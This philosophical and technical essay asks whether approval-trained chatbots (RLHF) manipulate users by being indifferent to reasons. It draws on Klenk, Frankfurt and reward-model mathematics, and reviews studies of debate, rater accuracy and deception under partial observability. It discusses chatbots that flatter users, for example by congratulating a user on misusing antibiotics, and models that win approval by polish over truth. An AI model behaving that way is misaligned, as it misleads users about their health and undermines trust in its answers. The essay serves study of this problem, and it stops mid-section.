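# Approval-Trained Chatbots and Indifference to Reasons

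## How chatbots are trained on approval, and what it means to be indifferent to reasons

Companies train AI chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers. Annotators compare answers, users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of answer that people rated highly. This is approval training, and its standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It helped turn programs that only continued a text into assistants that people want to use. It also means that chatbots answer the way they do partly because people responded well to such answers. Philosophers have long been suspicious of influence that someone selects for its effect on an audience. The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation in roughly those terms in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), and his definition doesn't require anyone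 to intend it. Whether approval-trained chatbots meet this definition is an open question.

In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot that she has a heavy cold and that tonight she will start taking antibiotics left over from last winter to get rid of it faster. The antibiotics won't help, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. The chatbot can tell her this, or it can give a reply she may well enjoy more, saying she is smart to get ahead of the illness and wishing her a quick recovery.

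The correction is the better answer, but it also matters why the chatbot gives it. Suppose it corrects her only because the people who rated medical answers happened to like corrections. She still hears something true and gets a good reason not to take the pills tonight. But on a subject where people prefer to hear that they are right, the same training would produce agreement, and she couldn't tell from the text that anything had changed. People who take advice generally assume that the adviser would have said something else if the facts had been different.

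### From predicting text to pleasing raters

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a neural network on an enormous body of writing until it is good at predicting the next piece of text. The resulting model can continue a message about colds like a medical leaflet or like a confident stranger on a forum, because its training text contains both.

In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on sample answers, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes as "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". This is still training by imitation, like the stage before it, but afterward the model answers questions instead of merely continuing them.

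Approval comes in at the next step, when the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt and an annotator picks the better one. In the canonical version of RLHF, which *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) lays out, the record of each comparison contains the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not the annotator's reasons. If one annotator prefers the correction about antibiotics because she knows what causes colds, and another prefers it because it is longer and sounds like a doctor, their records are identical.

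Human judgments are slow and expensive, so developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers raters prefer. The usual starting point is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is a score that can take any value, divide top and bottom by the numerator, and the rule becomes

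$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two answers to it, $y \succ y'$ means that the rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer one point ahead wins about 73% of the time, and one three points ahead wins about 95% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions. A high score therefore means only that raters would probably choose that answer over the alternatives.

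To build the reward model, developers usually take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and give it a new final layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In the notation of *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), slightly simplified, that means minimizing

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

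where $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all the comparisons. The quantity is large when the reward model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one. The method treats disagreement among raters as noise around one underlying strength. If three raters in four like the answer that congratulates the user on her antibiotics, that answer ends up about 1.1 points ahead (the logarithm of three), and the fourth rater's objection counts as noise, even if the fourth rater is the only one who knows any medicine.

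Now the chatbot itself can train against the reward model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. The aim is to find the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]\Big].$$

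$D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ gives the chatbot's probability for each possible answer to $x$. The first term is the average score of the chatbot's answers. The second term penalizes the chatbot for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the fine-tuned model from which this stage began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from that model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the chatbot's answers, and it is zero when the two models' probabilities are the same. The number $\beta > 0$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

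The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the judgment of human raters. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the penalty keeps the chatbot's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. When answers are less similar, the scores become unreliable, and a chatbot can get a high score with answers that no rater would like. Researchers call this failure overoptimization. To study it cheaply, Gao and colleagues (2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained a smaller one to imitate it.

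Optimization pressure is how strongly this training pushes a model towards high-scoring answers, and its effect can be calculated from the objective. At the exact optimum, the odds of giving answer $y$ rather than $y'$ equal the starting model's odds multiplied by $e^{(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))/\beta}$. In the earlier example, the congratulating answer scores 1.1 points higher because three in four raters preferred it. Suppose the starting model congratulates and corrects equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the trained chatbot congratulates three times for every correction, which matches the split among raters. With stronger pressure, at $\beta = 0.2$, it congratulates 243 times for every correction. These values of $\beta$ are only illustrative, and real training stops short of the optimum, but in general strong pressure turns a moderate preference among raters into something the model does almost every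 time. This effect isn't specific to flattery, since if three in four raters had preferred the correction, the chatbot would correct 243 times for every congratulation.

Commercial training is messier than the formula. OpenAI says it tries to reward several things at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. It says the relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model. Users can be raters too, since the company has trained on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

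A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as the known answer to a maths problem or a test that a program must pass, so the score doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the answer. By 2026 developers were combining such checks with preference scores and with rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that another language model marks one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) both describe this shift.

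### Klenk's criterion

A theory of manipulation has to distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reviews the main attempts and finds problems with all of them. One view defines manipulation as hidden influence, but the victim of a guilt trip often sees exactly what is happening. Another defines it as influence that bypasses the target's reason. This idea is still used in AI testing, where *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening people's capacity to reason. A third view treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to get someone to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion. This describes fraud well but is a poor fit for nagging.

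Klenk looks instead at how the influencer chose the method. In the version he defends in *(Online) manipulation* (2021), a person manipulates you if she aims to get you to do, think or feel something by a certain method and disregards whether that method reveals to you whatever reasons you have for doing, thinking or feeling it. He explains that the manipulator would have picked the method even if it had revealed no reasons.

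Revealing a reason means showing someone a consideration that actually supports the belief, feeling or action in question. The chatbot reveals a reason for the user not to take her antibiotics when it tells her that viruses cause colds. Praising her initiative gives her no information about whether to take them. An emotional appeal can also reveal a reason, if the emotion fits the situation and the speaker chose the appeal for that reason.

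On Klenk's definition, someone can care about another person's reasons and still manipulate that person by making no attempt to show them those reasons. He gives the example of parents who care a good deal about what is good for a small child but use whatever gets the child to do it. Much ordinary selling also counts as manipulation. Klenk accepts this result because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and he suspects that it is often permissible with young children. So finding that a chatbot manipulates its users in this sense would not settle how bad that is.

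In 2021 Klenk called manipulation "careless" influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) explains that he gave up the word because it made people think of someone lazy, whereas the typical manipulator plans with great care and is indifferent only to whether the method reveals reasons. In the chapter *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) writes of negligence and compares manipulation with what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

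A second change matters more for machines. The 2021 definition is about someone who aims and disregards, and it is not obvious that a chatbot does either. The 2024 definition keeps both parts but does not require a mind. On this definition, manipulation is influence that has a purpose, where the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of method. Requiring a purpose rules out accidents, such as the intimidating effect that a very tall person may have on others. But Klenk reads "purpose" as function. His example is the "roach motel", a subscription that is very difficult to cancel. The design has the function of locking customers in, and that function explains the design even if no designer ever intended it. Likewise, the "watch next" list on a video site has the function of keeping people watching, and the process that fills the list does not depend on whether a video gives the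 viewer any reason to watch it.

Klenk takes a case from writing on web design that is even closer to approval training. Software can show different versions of a page to different visitors and automatically install whichever version sells most. The site's owner may never look at the winning version, which may be full of dirty tricks. Klenk thinks it fair to call the result manipulative even though nobody intended to trick anyone, because the owner did not care how the page achieved its effect. RLHF also favors what did well with people. But a rater is supposed to judge the answer, while a shopper just buys or leaves, and the strength of the comparison depends largely on how much that difference matters.

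Klenk did not apply the criterion to approval training. He wrote in early 2024 that applications like ChatGPT could not yet tune their output towards any goal other than predicting text, and he placed chatbots optimized for influence in the future. His description was already out of date, because OpenAI had been training ChatGPT on human preferences from the start. Yet later in the same article he discusses this kind of training as a possible remedy for manipulation, in which people could label manipulative answers and developers could train the model to avoid them. He doubts that it would work well, because people have a poor record of noticing manipulation.

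### The politician who argues well

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, by the philosopher Moti Gorin (2014), argues that people can be manipulated with good arguments. A manipulator who cares only about what works will use bad reasons when those work and good ones when those work better, so whether a reason is good is incidental to her. A chatbot could therefore manipulate a user even when it tells her the truth about antibiotics and gives her the right reason.

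Gorin's main example is Candidate Green, who is running for president only to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows that she would lose if she campaigned mainly on this. So she asks polling experts what voters care about, adopts the most popular position on everything except emissions, argues for these positions persuasively, and wins. Gorin lets the reader suppose that the popular policies were also correct. In that case, the voters did what they had good reason to do, and did it for those reasons, with their judgment unimpaired. Green still seems to have manipulated them, because she chose those positions only for their popularity.

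The example may prove less than it seems to, because Green has an ulterior aim that most of her voters oppose, and that may be what bothers us about her. Klenk gives a simpler version, which he credits to another of Gorin's papers, in which a politician has no hidden climate plan and gives rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win. Klenk still has a "lingering sense" that she acts manipulatively, since she would drop the arguments as soon as something else worked better. This version is a better model for a chatbot, which need not have a hidden plan, but the intuition that something is wrong is also weaker. A reader who feels no unease about a politician who wins votes by being right will not be much troubled by a chatbot that wins approval in the same way.

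Even in the bare version, the voters' luck depends on their own good sense. The politician argues well to them because they reward argument, and she would give something else to voters who didn't.

### How to test for indifference

The text of a message does not by itself show what function it serves. Klenk writes that manipulative influence does not "wear its manipulativeness on the sleeve"; reminding someone of a promise, for example, can be part of a guilt trip or perfectly fair. He therefore suggests a counterfactual test, which compares what the system said with what it would have said to the same person in the same situation if the aim had been to reveal reasons. A discrepancy suggests indifference.

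The test is easy to apply to the antibiotics case. If the chatbot had aimed to reveal reasons, it would have mentioned viruses. If it congratulated her instead, its response differs from the one it would have given with that aim.

The test is harder to apply when the chatbot is mistaken. Suppose its training data had left it with the false belief (or whatever stands in for belief in a language model) that antibiotics cure colds. It would then have told her to go ahead even if its only function were to reveal reasons. We call a doctor who does the same because of outdated knowledge wrong, not manipulative. So a fair comparison has to change only the model's aim and hold fixed what it has learned. That makes the test much more demanding, since an experimenter has to find out what the model has learned independently of what it says to users.

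The politician also passes the test, because her arguments are exactly the ones a sincere candidate would have given. Her case is a good reason to treat the test as only an indicator, as Klenk does. A mismatch is evidence of indifference, but a speaker may still be indifferent without one.

Klenk's earlier article contains a different counterfactual test, by which Green does count as manipulative. Klenk asks whether the designers of Headspace, a meditation app, would have chosen its push notifications even if the notifications had revealed no reasons to be mindful. If they would have, say because notifications bring people back to the app, the influence is manipulative. For Green, the question is what she would have argued for if the polls had favoured bad policies. For the chatbot, we keep the facts about colds and antibiotics the same and change the raters' tastes. If a chatbot trained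 on those other raters would have congratulated the user, then the correction she received seems to have been due to the raters' tastes.

But no chatbot trained on ratings could pass a test this general. We can always imagine raters who love medical errors, and a chatbot trained on their ratings would make those errors. A doctor who had gone to a bad enough medical school would also give bad advice, yet nobody concludes from this that actual doctors are indifferent to reasons. The test needs a limit on which raters we may imagine, and Klenk does not give one. If the real raters prefer corrections because they checked the facts, it may not matter that other people would have preferred something else.

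Klenk acknowledges that his criterion might be too broad. Generative AI could turn out to be necessarily manipulative, which would erase the line between its legitimate and illegitimate uses. In 2021 he came close to accepting this. He wrote that most AI systems could not even grasp causality, let alone what it is for one thing to be a reason for another, so it was doubtful whether a machine could aim to reveal reasons at all. On that view, how developers train a chatbot would make no difference. His later, functional reading is less restrictive. If a roach motel can have the function of trapping customers without understanding them, then a chatbot's answers could have the function of revealing reasons, provided that the chatbot gives them because they reveal reasons. With approval training, it is hard to say why the chatbot gives the answers it does. The most immediate explanation is the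 score, but the score depends on the judgments of raters, some of whom had good reasons for their preferences, and a company decided to train on such judgments.

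## The case that approval training makes chatbots indifferent to reasons

If Klenk's criterion is right, there is a short argument that approval-trained chatbots manipulate the people they talk to:

1. Approval training selects a chatbot's answers for the approval they are likely to win.
2. Answers can win approval by giving people good reasons, but also by flattering them or sounding confident.
3. So the chatbot influences people in the way it does because that way wins approval, even when its answer happens to be sound.
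4. Influence is manipulative if it has a purpose and the aim of revealing reasons does not explain its method.
5. So approval-trained chatbots manipulate their users.

The argument depends mostly on the inference to line 3, which is weak as it stands. Students can pass an exam by cheating, but some pass because they know the subject. The argument also needs the claim that, under approval training, good reasons are just one way of getting a high score.

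The mathematics of RLHF supports that claim. Suppose one answer to the user with the cold explains that antibiotics don't act on viruses, and another praises her for looking after herself. If raters like the two equally, both get the same score, and at the optimum training leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the praise scores 0.2 points higher, it wins only 55% of comparisons, but training with $\beta = 0.2$ multiplies the odds in its favour by 2.7. Only the scores enter the calculation, so the reason in the first answer makes a difference only if raters respond to it.

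So a chatbot that argues well because good arguments score well resembles Gorin's politician, who argues well because it wins votes. She would change her tactics for different voters, and approval training can likewise change a chatbot's tactics from one topic to the next. Raters who know some medicine may prefer the explanation about viruses but prefer praise when someone shares a poem, and training would reinforce both preferences. This version of the argument requires only that actual raters reward something other than reasons on some questions, not that they prefer medical errors.

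The comparison isn't perfect, because the politician can still change her tactics, while a chatbot's tendencies stop changing when its training ends. But the web page that won its sales test also stays the same after the software installs it, and Klenk still thinks it fair to call that page manipulative.

Even when a chatbot gives the user a real reason, it matters why it does so, on the view Klenk defends in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*. He discusses Cronometer, a nutrition app that emails its customers to say that most people who log an activity in their first week keep using the app. The email gives customers a reason to log something. But if the app gives reasons only because they happen to be the most reliable way to get people to act, Klenk thinks its real aim is to make the action as likely as possible. He grants that software may reveal reasons as a means, for example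 to build trust, but he doubts that it does so as a "final end", and he concludes that it manipulates.

Taken literally, this requirement is too strict. A doctor explains what a vaccine does so that her patient will agree to have it. She isn't manipulating him if she would have refused to use a method that hid the reasons from him. So revealing reasons needn't be her final aim, as long as she won't use methods that hide them. Approval training seems to fail even this weaker requirement, since its objective doesn't rule out popular answers that give no reasons.

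The argument claims too much here, because the objective has a second term, a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to the fine-tuned model it started from. That model learned partly from sample answers by people, some of whom were presumably trying to explain things to a reader. If the trained chatbot explains about viruses, the explanation may owe more to those writers than to the raters. When raters like two answers equally, the starting model alone determines their relative odds. So line 3 is true only to the extent that approval determines which answer the chatbot gives, which increases with optimization pressure. This difference in degree is hard to reconcile with the 2021 article, in which Klenk holds that an action either is or isn't manipulative, even if its wrongness comes in degrees.

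### Bullshit and manipulation

The complaint resembles Frankfurt's account in *On Bullshit*, which says the essence of bullshit is "indifference to how things really are". A liar has to pay attention to the truth because he wants people to believe something he takes to be false, whereas a bullshitter picks or invents claims to suit his purpose and doesn't care whether they are true. The claims may well be true, but Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing and is still a fake because of where it came from. Bullshit can also be carefully crafted. Frankfurt finds the classic cases in advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people use market research, polling and psychological testing to get every word right, a process not far from approval training.

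But Frankfurt also thinks that a bullshitter necessarily deceives people about what he is up to, and it isn't obvious that a program has aims to deceive anyone about. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes up a distinction that Hicks, Humphries and Slater drew in 2024 to deal with such cases. Soft bullshit is speech or text produced with no concern for truth and no hidden agenda. Hard bullshit is also meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. Hicks and his co-authors argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because its designers built it to produce convincing text and not to represent the world. They suggest more tentatively that the output may also be hard bullshit if the design gives the program something like intentions, since the designers made it sound concerned with truth. Liang and colleagues treat AI systems as capable of bullshit in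 Frankfurt's full sense. They also tried to measure how much training on user satisfaction weakens the link between a model's claims and its beliefs.

The case for soft bullshit rests mainly on next-word prediction, so it would apply even to a model that no rater had judged. It doesn't show that the model manipulates anyone, because manipulation also requires that the model's answers have the purpose of affecting an audience.

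Klenk calls manipulation a "super-category of bullshit". It includes conduct as well as speech, and it involves indifference to reasons rather than to truth. An estate agent who bakes cookies before a viewing to make the house smell like a home makes no claims, but Klenk counts this as manipulation because the smell gives buyers no reason to buy.

People can be indifferent to reasons without being indifferent to truth. A liar, for example, keeps track of the truth but has no interest in showing his victim reasons. A speaker who says only true things but selects them for their effect is closer to a chatbot. The chatbot could tell the user that rest helps and most colds pass within ten days, because raters punish errors, but say nothing about the antibiotics, because raters dislike being contradicted. Even a true belief can come from manipulation. Klenk imagines that Desdemona really had been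 unfaithful to Othello. Othello would then have been right about her, but he could still complain about how Iago convinced him.

The reverse is harder to find, but one of Frankfurt's stories may be an example. Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out, told her visitor, Ludwig Wittgenstein, that she felt "just like a dog that has been run over". Wittgenstein was disgusted and told her that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. As Frankfurt reads the story, Wittgenstein objected because she wasn't trying to describe her feeling accurately. But if she chose the words to show him how bad she felt, she was giving him a real reason for sympathy.

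If Pascal's remark counts as bullshit, then some bullshit isn't manipulative, and manipulation doesn't include all bullshit. The output of a pure text predictor may be another example, since it may be soft bullshit without having any purpose regarding its readers. Bullshit and manipulation therefore seem to overlap. So the argument about approval training could succeed even if chatbots were nearly always accurate, and proof that they bullshit would not be enough to establish it.

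### Whether seeking approval is seeking to influence

Klenk's criterion applies only to influence with a purpose, and approval is an odd purpose. A chatbot that congratulates the user on her antibiotics has no stake in whether she takes them. It resembles the Fourth of July orator in Frankfurt's example of "humbug", a close relative of bullshit. The orator wants his audience to think of him as a patriot and doesn't care what they believe about the Founding Fathers.

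Klenk's 2021 definition covers feelings and actions as well as beliefs, so approval counts as an effect, whether the user enjoys an answer or clicks thumbs-up. Praise that pleases her without showing her anything to be pleased about therefore meets the criterion with respect to her pleasure. But the worrying part of the example is her taking the antibiotics, which on this reading could be a side effect, and Klenk's definition excludes accidental effects.

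Seeking approval becomes a way of influencing beliefs when the approval depends on belief. People can enjoy a limerick without believing it, but they rarely approve of medical advice unless they think it is correct. To win approval, medical advice therefore has to convince people, just as the politician has to convince voters to win votes. Training on such approval favours whatever makes medical answers convincing, so part of the answers' function is to convince people.

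Agreement is a harder case. The user already believed that the antibiotics would help, and the chatbot wins her approval partly by preserving that belief, since raising doubts would please her less. But her approval doesn't depend on what she does afterwards, since she would have given the praise the same rating if she had forgotten to take the pills. The argument is strongest for feelings and for the beliefs on which approval depends. It is weaker for what users go on to do, although this may be where most of the harm occurs.

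The people whose approval counts in training also differ from the people who later read the answers. But developers use hired annotators as stand-ins for users. So even if annotators supplied all the ratings, it seems too clever to say that the chatbot's answers have the function of pleasing annotators and no function regarding the user with the cold. A web page chosen because it sold well to earlier visitors is still meant to sell to later ones. When developers train on users' own clicks, they don't need stand-ins.

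### Klenk's own cautions

Klenk remarked in 2024 that ChatGPT could not yet pursue any goal beyond predicting text. A pure text predictor can't manipulate its readers, even if it is indifferent to reasons, because it has no goal of influencing them. This argument doesn't apply to chatbots trained on people's preferences, because that training selects answers for their effect on people.

Klenk's example of a chatbot that might manipulate is a customer-service bot that learns to increase sales. Approval training differs from this because a person can approve of an answer without buying anything. But his definition of manipulation doesn't require a commercial goal, and the difference is small where approval depends on being convinced.

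The same article also reports that in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on human demonstrations and rankings, and its output was more truthful and less toxic than the original's. A defender of the argument can accept this, because a system can become more truthful and still have no aim of revealing reasons. But nobody should take the argument to mean that a chatbot was better before its approval training, because the original model was at least as indifferent to reasons and was less truthful.

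Klenk's warning that generative AI might turn out to be necessarily manipulative is harder to answer. It rests partly on his earlier chapter, where he argues that software learns only correlations. It might learn, for example, that people in their late twenties who are interested in travel also like new experiences, and predict that the prospect of a new place will excite them. He thinks this falls short of grasping a reason. What someone has reason to do is not simply what she wants at the moment, so nobody can infer it from her behaviour or that of people like her. Ratings are also behaviour, so if Klenk is right, a model couldn't learn what reasons people have from any number of ratings, and every chatbot would be manipulative.

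One response is to accept this conclusion but deny that it is alarming, because Klenk thinks manipulation often involves only a "slight blemish", in that persuasion would have been preferable if it had worked as well. But on this view, we would learn nothing about approval training in particular by calling it "manipulative".

A better response is to drop the claim about what software can grasp and look only at what its training selects for. The charge of indifference to reasons then doesn't apply to pure text prediction or to training on maths problems with known answers, because neither selects answers for their effect on people. Even developers who rely on human judgment could tell raters to ignore how much they like an answer and score only whether it gives the reasons that really support its conclusion. Such training would select for answers that reveal those reasons, as far as raters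 could tell real reasons from imitations.

This keeps the criterion from covering every generative system, and it identifies a specific fault in ordinary approval training, which is that it rewards approval regardless of how an answer gets it. But it also makes the verdict depend on how raters judge answers.

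## The case that approval from thoughtful raters tracks reasons indirectly

Suppose nurses rate a chatbot's answers to a user who has leftover antibiotics. One answer explains that antibiotics don't act on viruses, and another congratulates her on having the pills. The nurses prefer the explanation because it gives her a reason to leave the pills alone, and training then makes such explanations more common. The chatbot now gives explanations because raters approved of them, and raters approved of them because they revealed reasons. If the chatbot answers as it does partly because of why the raters approved, then it isn't indifferent to reasons by Klenk's criterion.

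A defender of approval training can argue that chatbots track reasons indirectly, by pleasing judges who respond to reasons. People often rely on similar arrangements. For example, a publisher who knows no chemistry can produce excellent chemistry textbooks by printing what chemists recommend. Students who learn from these books aren't merely lucky, because the chemists' judgment explains what is in them.

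### What an answer was selected for

The criterion depends on function, but Klenk doesn't settle on a theory of function and only mentions in a footnote that an artefact's goals might come from how people plan to use it or from what it lets them do. The theory that best suits approval training comes from the philosophy of biology. Ruth Millikan developed a version of it in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Karen Neander defended another in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991). Roughly, a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that caused selection to favour it, which requires neither intention nor understanding. Hearts regularly pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping is the heart's function.

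A trait can also have a function that it fails to perform. Millikan points out that most sperm never fertilize an egg, although that is what they are for. Likewise, a chatbot's answer could have the function of revealing reasons and still be wrong. This fits the earlier judgment that a doctor with outdated knowledge is mistaken rather than manipulative.

The theory also helps reconcile the claim that a chatbot explains things "because that wins approval" with the seemingly rival claim that it does so "because that reveals reasons". Neander imagines antelopes with a mutation that changes their haemoglobin. The change increases the oxygen they take up, which lets them live at higher altitudes and so have more offspring. These effects don't compete, since the mutation produces the later ones through the earlier ones. In the same way, an answer can win approval by revealing a reason. Neander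 gives priority to the effect closest to the trait itself, which here would be revealing the reason.

This works only if raters were responding to the reasons. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the point in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a toy that sorts balls by letting the small ones fall through holes. If all the small balls are green, green balls collect at the bottom, but the toy selected them for being small. Suppose the nurses liked the explanation about viruses because it was longer. Training would then have selected an answer that revealed a reason, but selected it for its length, and the reason would be a by-product, like the thumping of the heart. To find out which feature raters were responding to, we'd have to see what they choose when the longer answer gives worse reasons.

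Unlike the counterfactual test, the selected-effects theory also limits which cases matter. Imaginary raters who love medical errors don't affect the chatbot's function, because they had no part in its training. Similarly, a loud heartbeat might have scared off predators in some other environment, but nobody thinks this affects what our hearts are for.

Gorin's politician is an apparent counterexample because she seems to manipulate voters who respond to reasons. But she chooses her arguments herself, with the election in mind. A party could instead field hundreds of candidates who each argue in their own way, and keep the ones who win. The winners would argue well because voters responded to good arguments, but none of them would have chosen an argument for its popularity. It would be odd to call them manipulative, even if the party cared only about winning. Training resembles the party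 more than the politician, because it varies the answers and reinforces those that scored well, and the chatbot needn't have predicted anyone's reaction.

Training might teach a model to explain the facts or to work out what its audience wants to hear. Where raters know the subject, both habits produce the same answers and earn the same scores. A model with the second habit would be like Gorin's politician, because it would base each new answer on a prediction about approval. The example of the politician doesn't defeat the argument from selection, but it does show that a good selection history isn't enough to rule out a chatbot's indifference to reasons.

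### How often raters must catch the error

Suppose a rater compares a correct answer in plain prose with a wrong one that reads beautifully. She spots the error with probability $q$ and then picks the correct answer. Otherwise she picks the fluent one. The correct answer therefore wins a fraction $q$ of the comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model this fraction equals $\sigma$ of the difference in scores, so solving for the difference gives

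$$r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{fluent}} = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If raters spot the error 80% of the time, the correct answer scores 1.39 points higher than the wrong one. If they spot it only 40% of the time, it scores 0.41 points lower. Optimization magnifies both gaps. Suppose a model starts out giving the two answers equally often and is trained to the optimum with $\beta = 0.2$. With the better raters, it ends up giving 1,024 correct answers for every wrong one. With the worse raters, who still notice the error in two of every five judgments, it gives about 7.6 wrong answers for every correct one.

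In a mixed group, $q$ is the average rate at which raters catch the error. If three raters in ten always catch it and the other seven never do, $q$ is 0.3 and the wrong answer wins. Hiring a few experts therefore doesn't help much unless their judgments count for more than the other raters'.

The example assumes that raters who miss the error always prefer the fluent answer. If they chose at random instead, the correct answer would win $q + (1-q)/2$ of the comparisons, which is more than half whenever any raters spot the error. At $q = 0.4$, it would end up 0.85 points ahead. Ignorance alone therefore weakens the signal but doesn't reverse it. For that, raters must also be biased towards something wrong answers can have, such as polish or agreement.

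Raters' ignorance and bias both vary with the subject, so a chatbot rated by nurses might track reasons about colds but not about tax law.

A high $q$ doesn't guarantee that the chatbot reveals reasons, either. A nurse who already knows about viruses would also prefer a bare "don't take them" to the congratulation. Her rating tracks the truth, but she supplies the reason herself. Training selects answers for revealing reasons only if raters prefer answers with sound explanations both to equally correct answers without them and to answers with bad explanations that sound just as good.

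### Do raters reward good reasons?

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through a screening test and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. They asked the contractors to take truthfulness into account. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, the researchers prioritized helpfulness during training and the other two only in the final evaluation.

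On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the original GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The smallest version, however, did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size.

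These results don't isolate the effect of ratings, because InstructGPT also learned from answers that the contractors wrote. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and people who hadn't contributed to the training had similar preferences. So the ratings reflected more than individual quirks, though a bias toward fluent prose could be just as widely shared.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether selecting arguments for approval leads people to the truth. Judges chose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. Two AI models that had the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations really came from the text. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had them write up to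 16 versions of an argument, and a model that couldn't see the story picked the most convincing one.

With such debates, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%, and their accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive. This is good evidence for indirect reason-tracking, because selection was based only on what would convince a judge, yet it helped debaters defending the truth more than it helped their opponents. Since the judges hadn't read the story, they had little to rely on except the considerations the debaters presented.

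The same experiment had less comforting results in a condition called consultancy, where a single model was told to argue for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions. Human judges were right 78% of the time and AI judges 54%. The AI judges became less accurate when the researchers selected consultants for persuasiveness. Someone asking a chatbot about antibiotics is usually in the judge's position, with one adviser and no opponent. But ordinary chatbots aren't told to defend wrong answers, so the experiment probably overstates the danger. The good results for debate depended on checked quotations. Without them, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

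In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without the hidden text. They asked people about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, and arranged for about half of them to start from a false general belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

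The improvement is real, but it has a small effect in the formula for raters. Judges who are right 48.8% of the time would place the correct answer slightly behind, and judges who are right 57.6% of the time would place it only 0.3 points ahead.

Results for AI judges were mixed. When the researchers gave them no prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. In an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

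### What raters can't see

Even careful raters go wrong when they see only part of what matters. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a chatbot's summary of a web search usually hasn't read the pages it found. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF selects for in such cases. They assume a fairly sensible rater who forms a belief about what happened from the part she can see. The better an option looks given that belief, the more likely she is to choose it.

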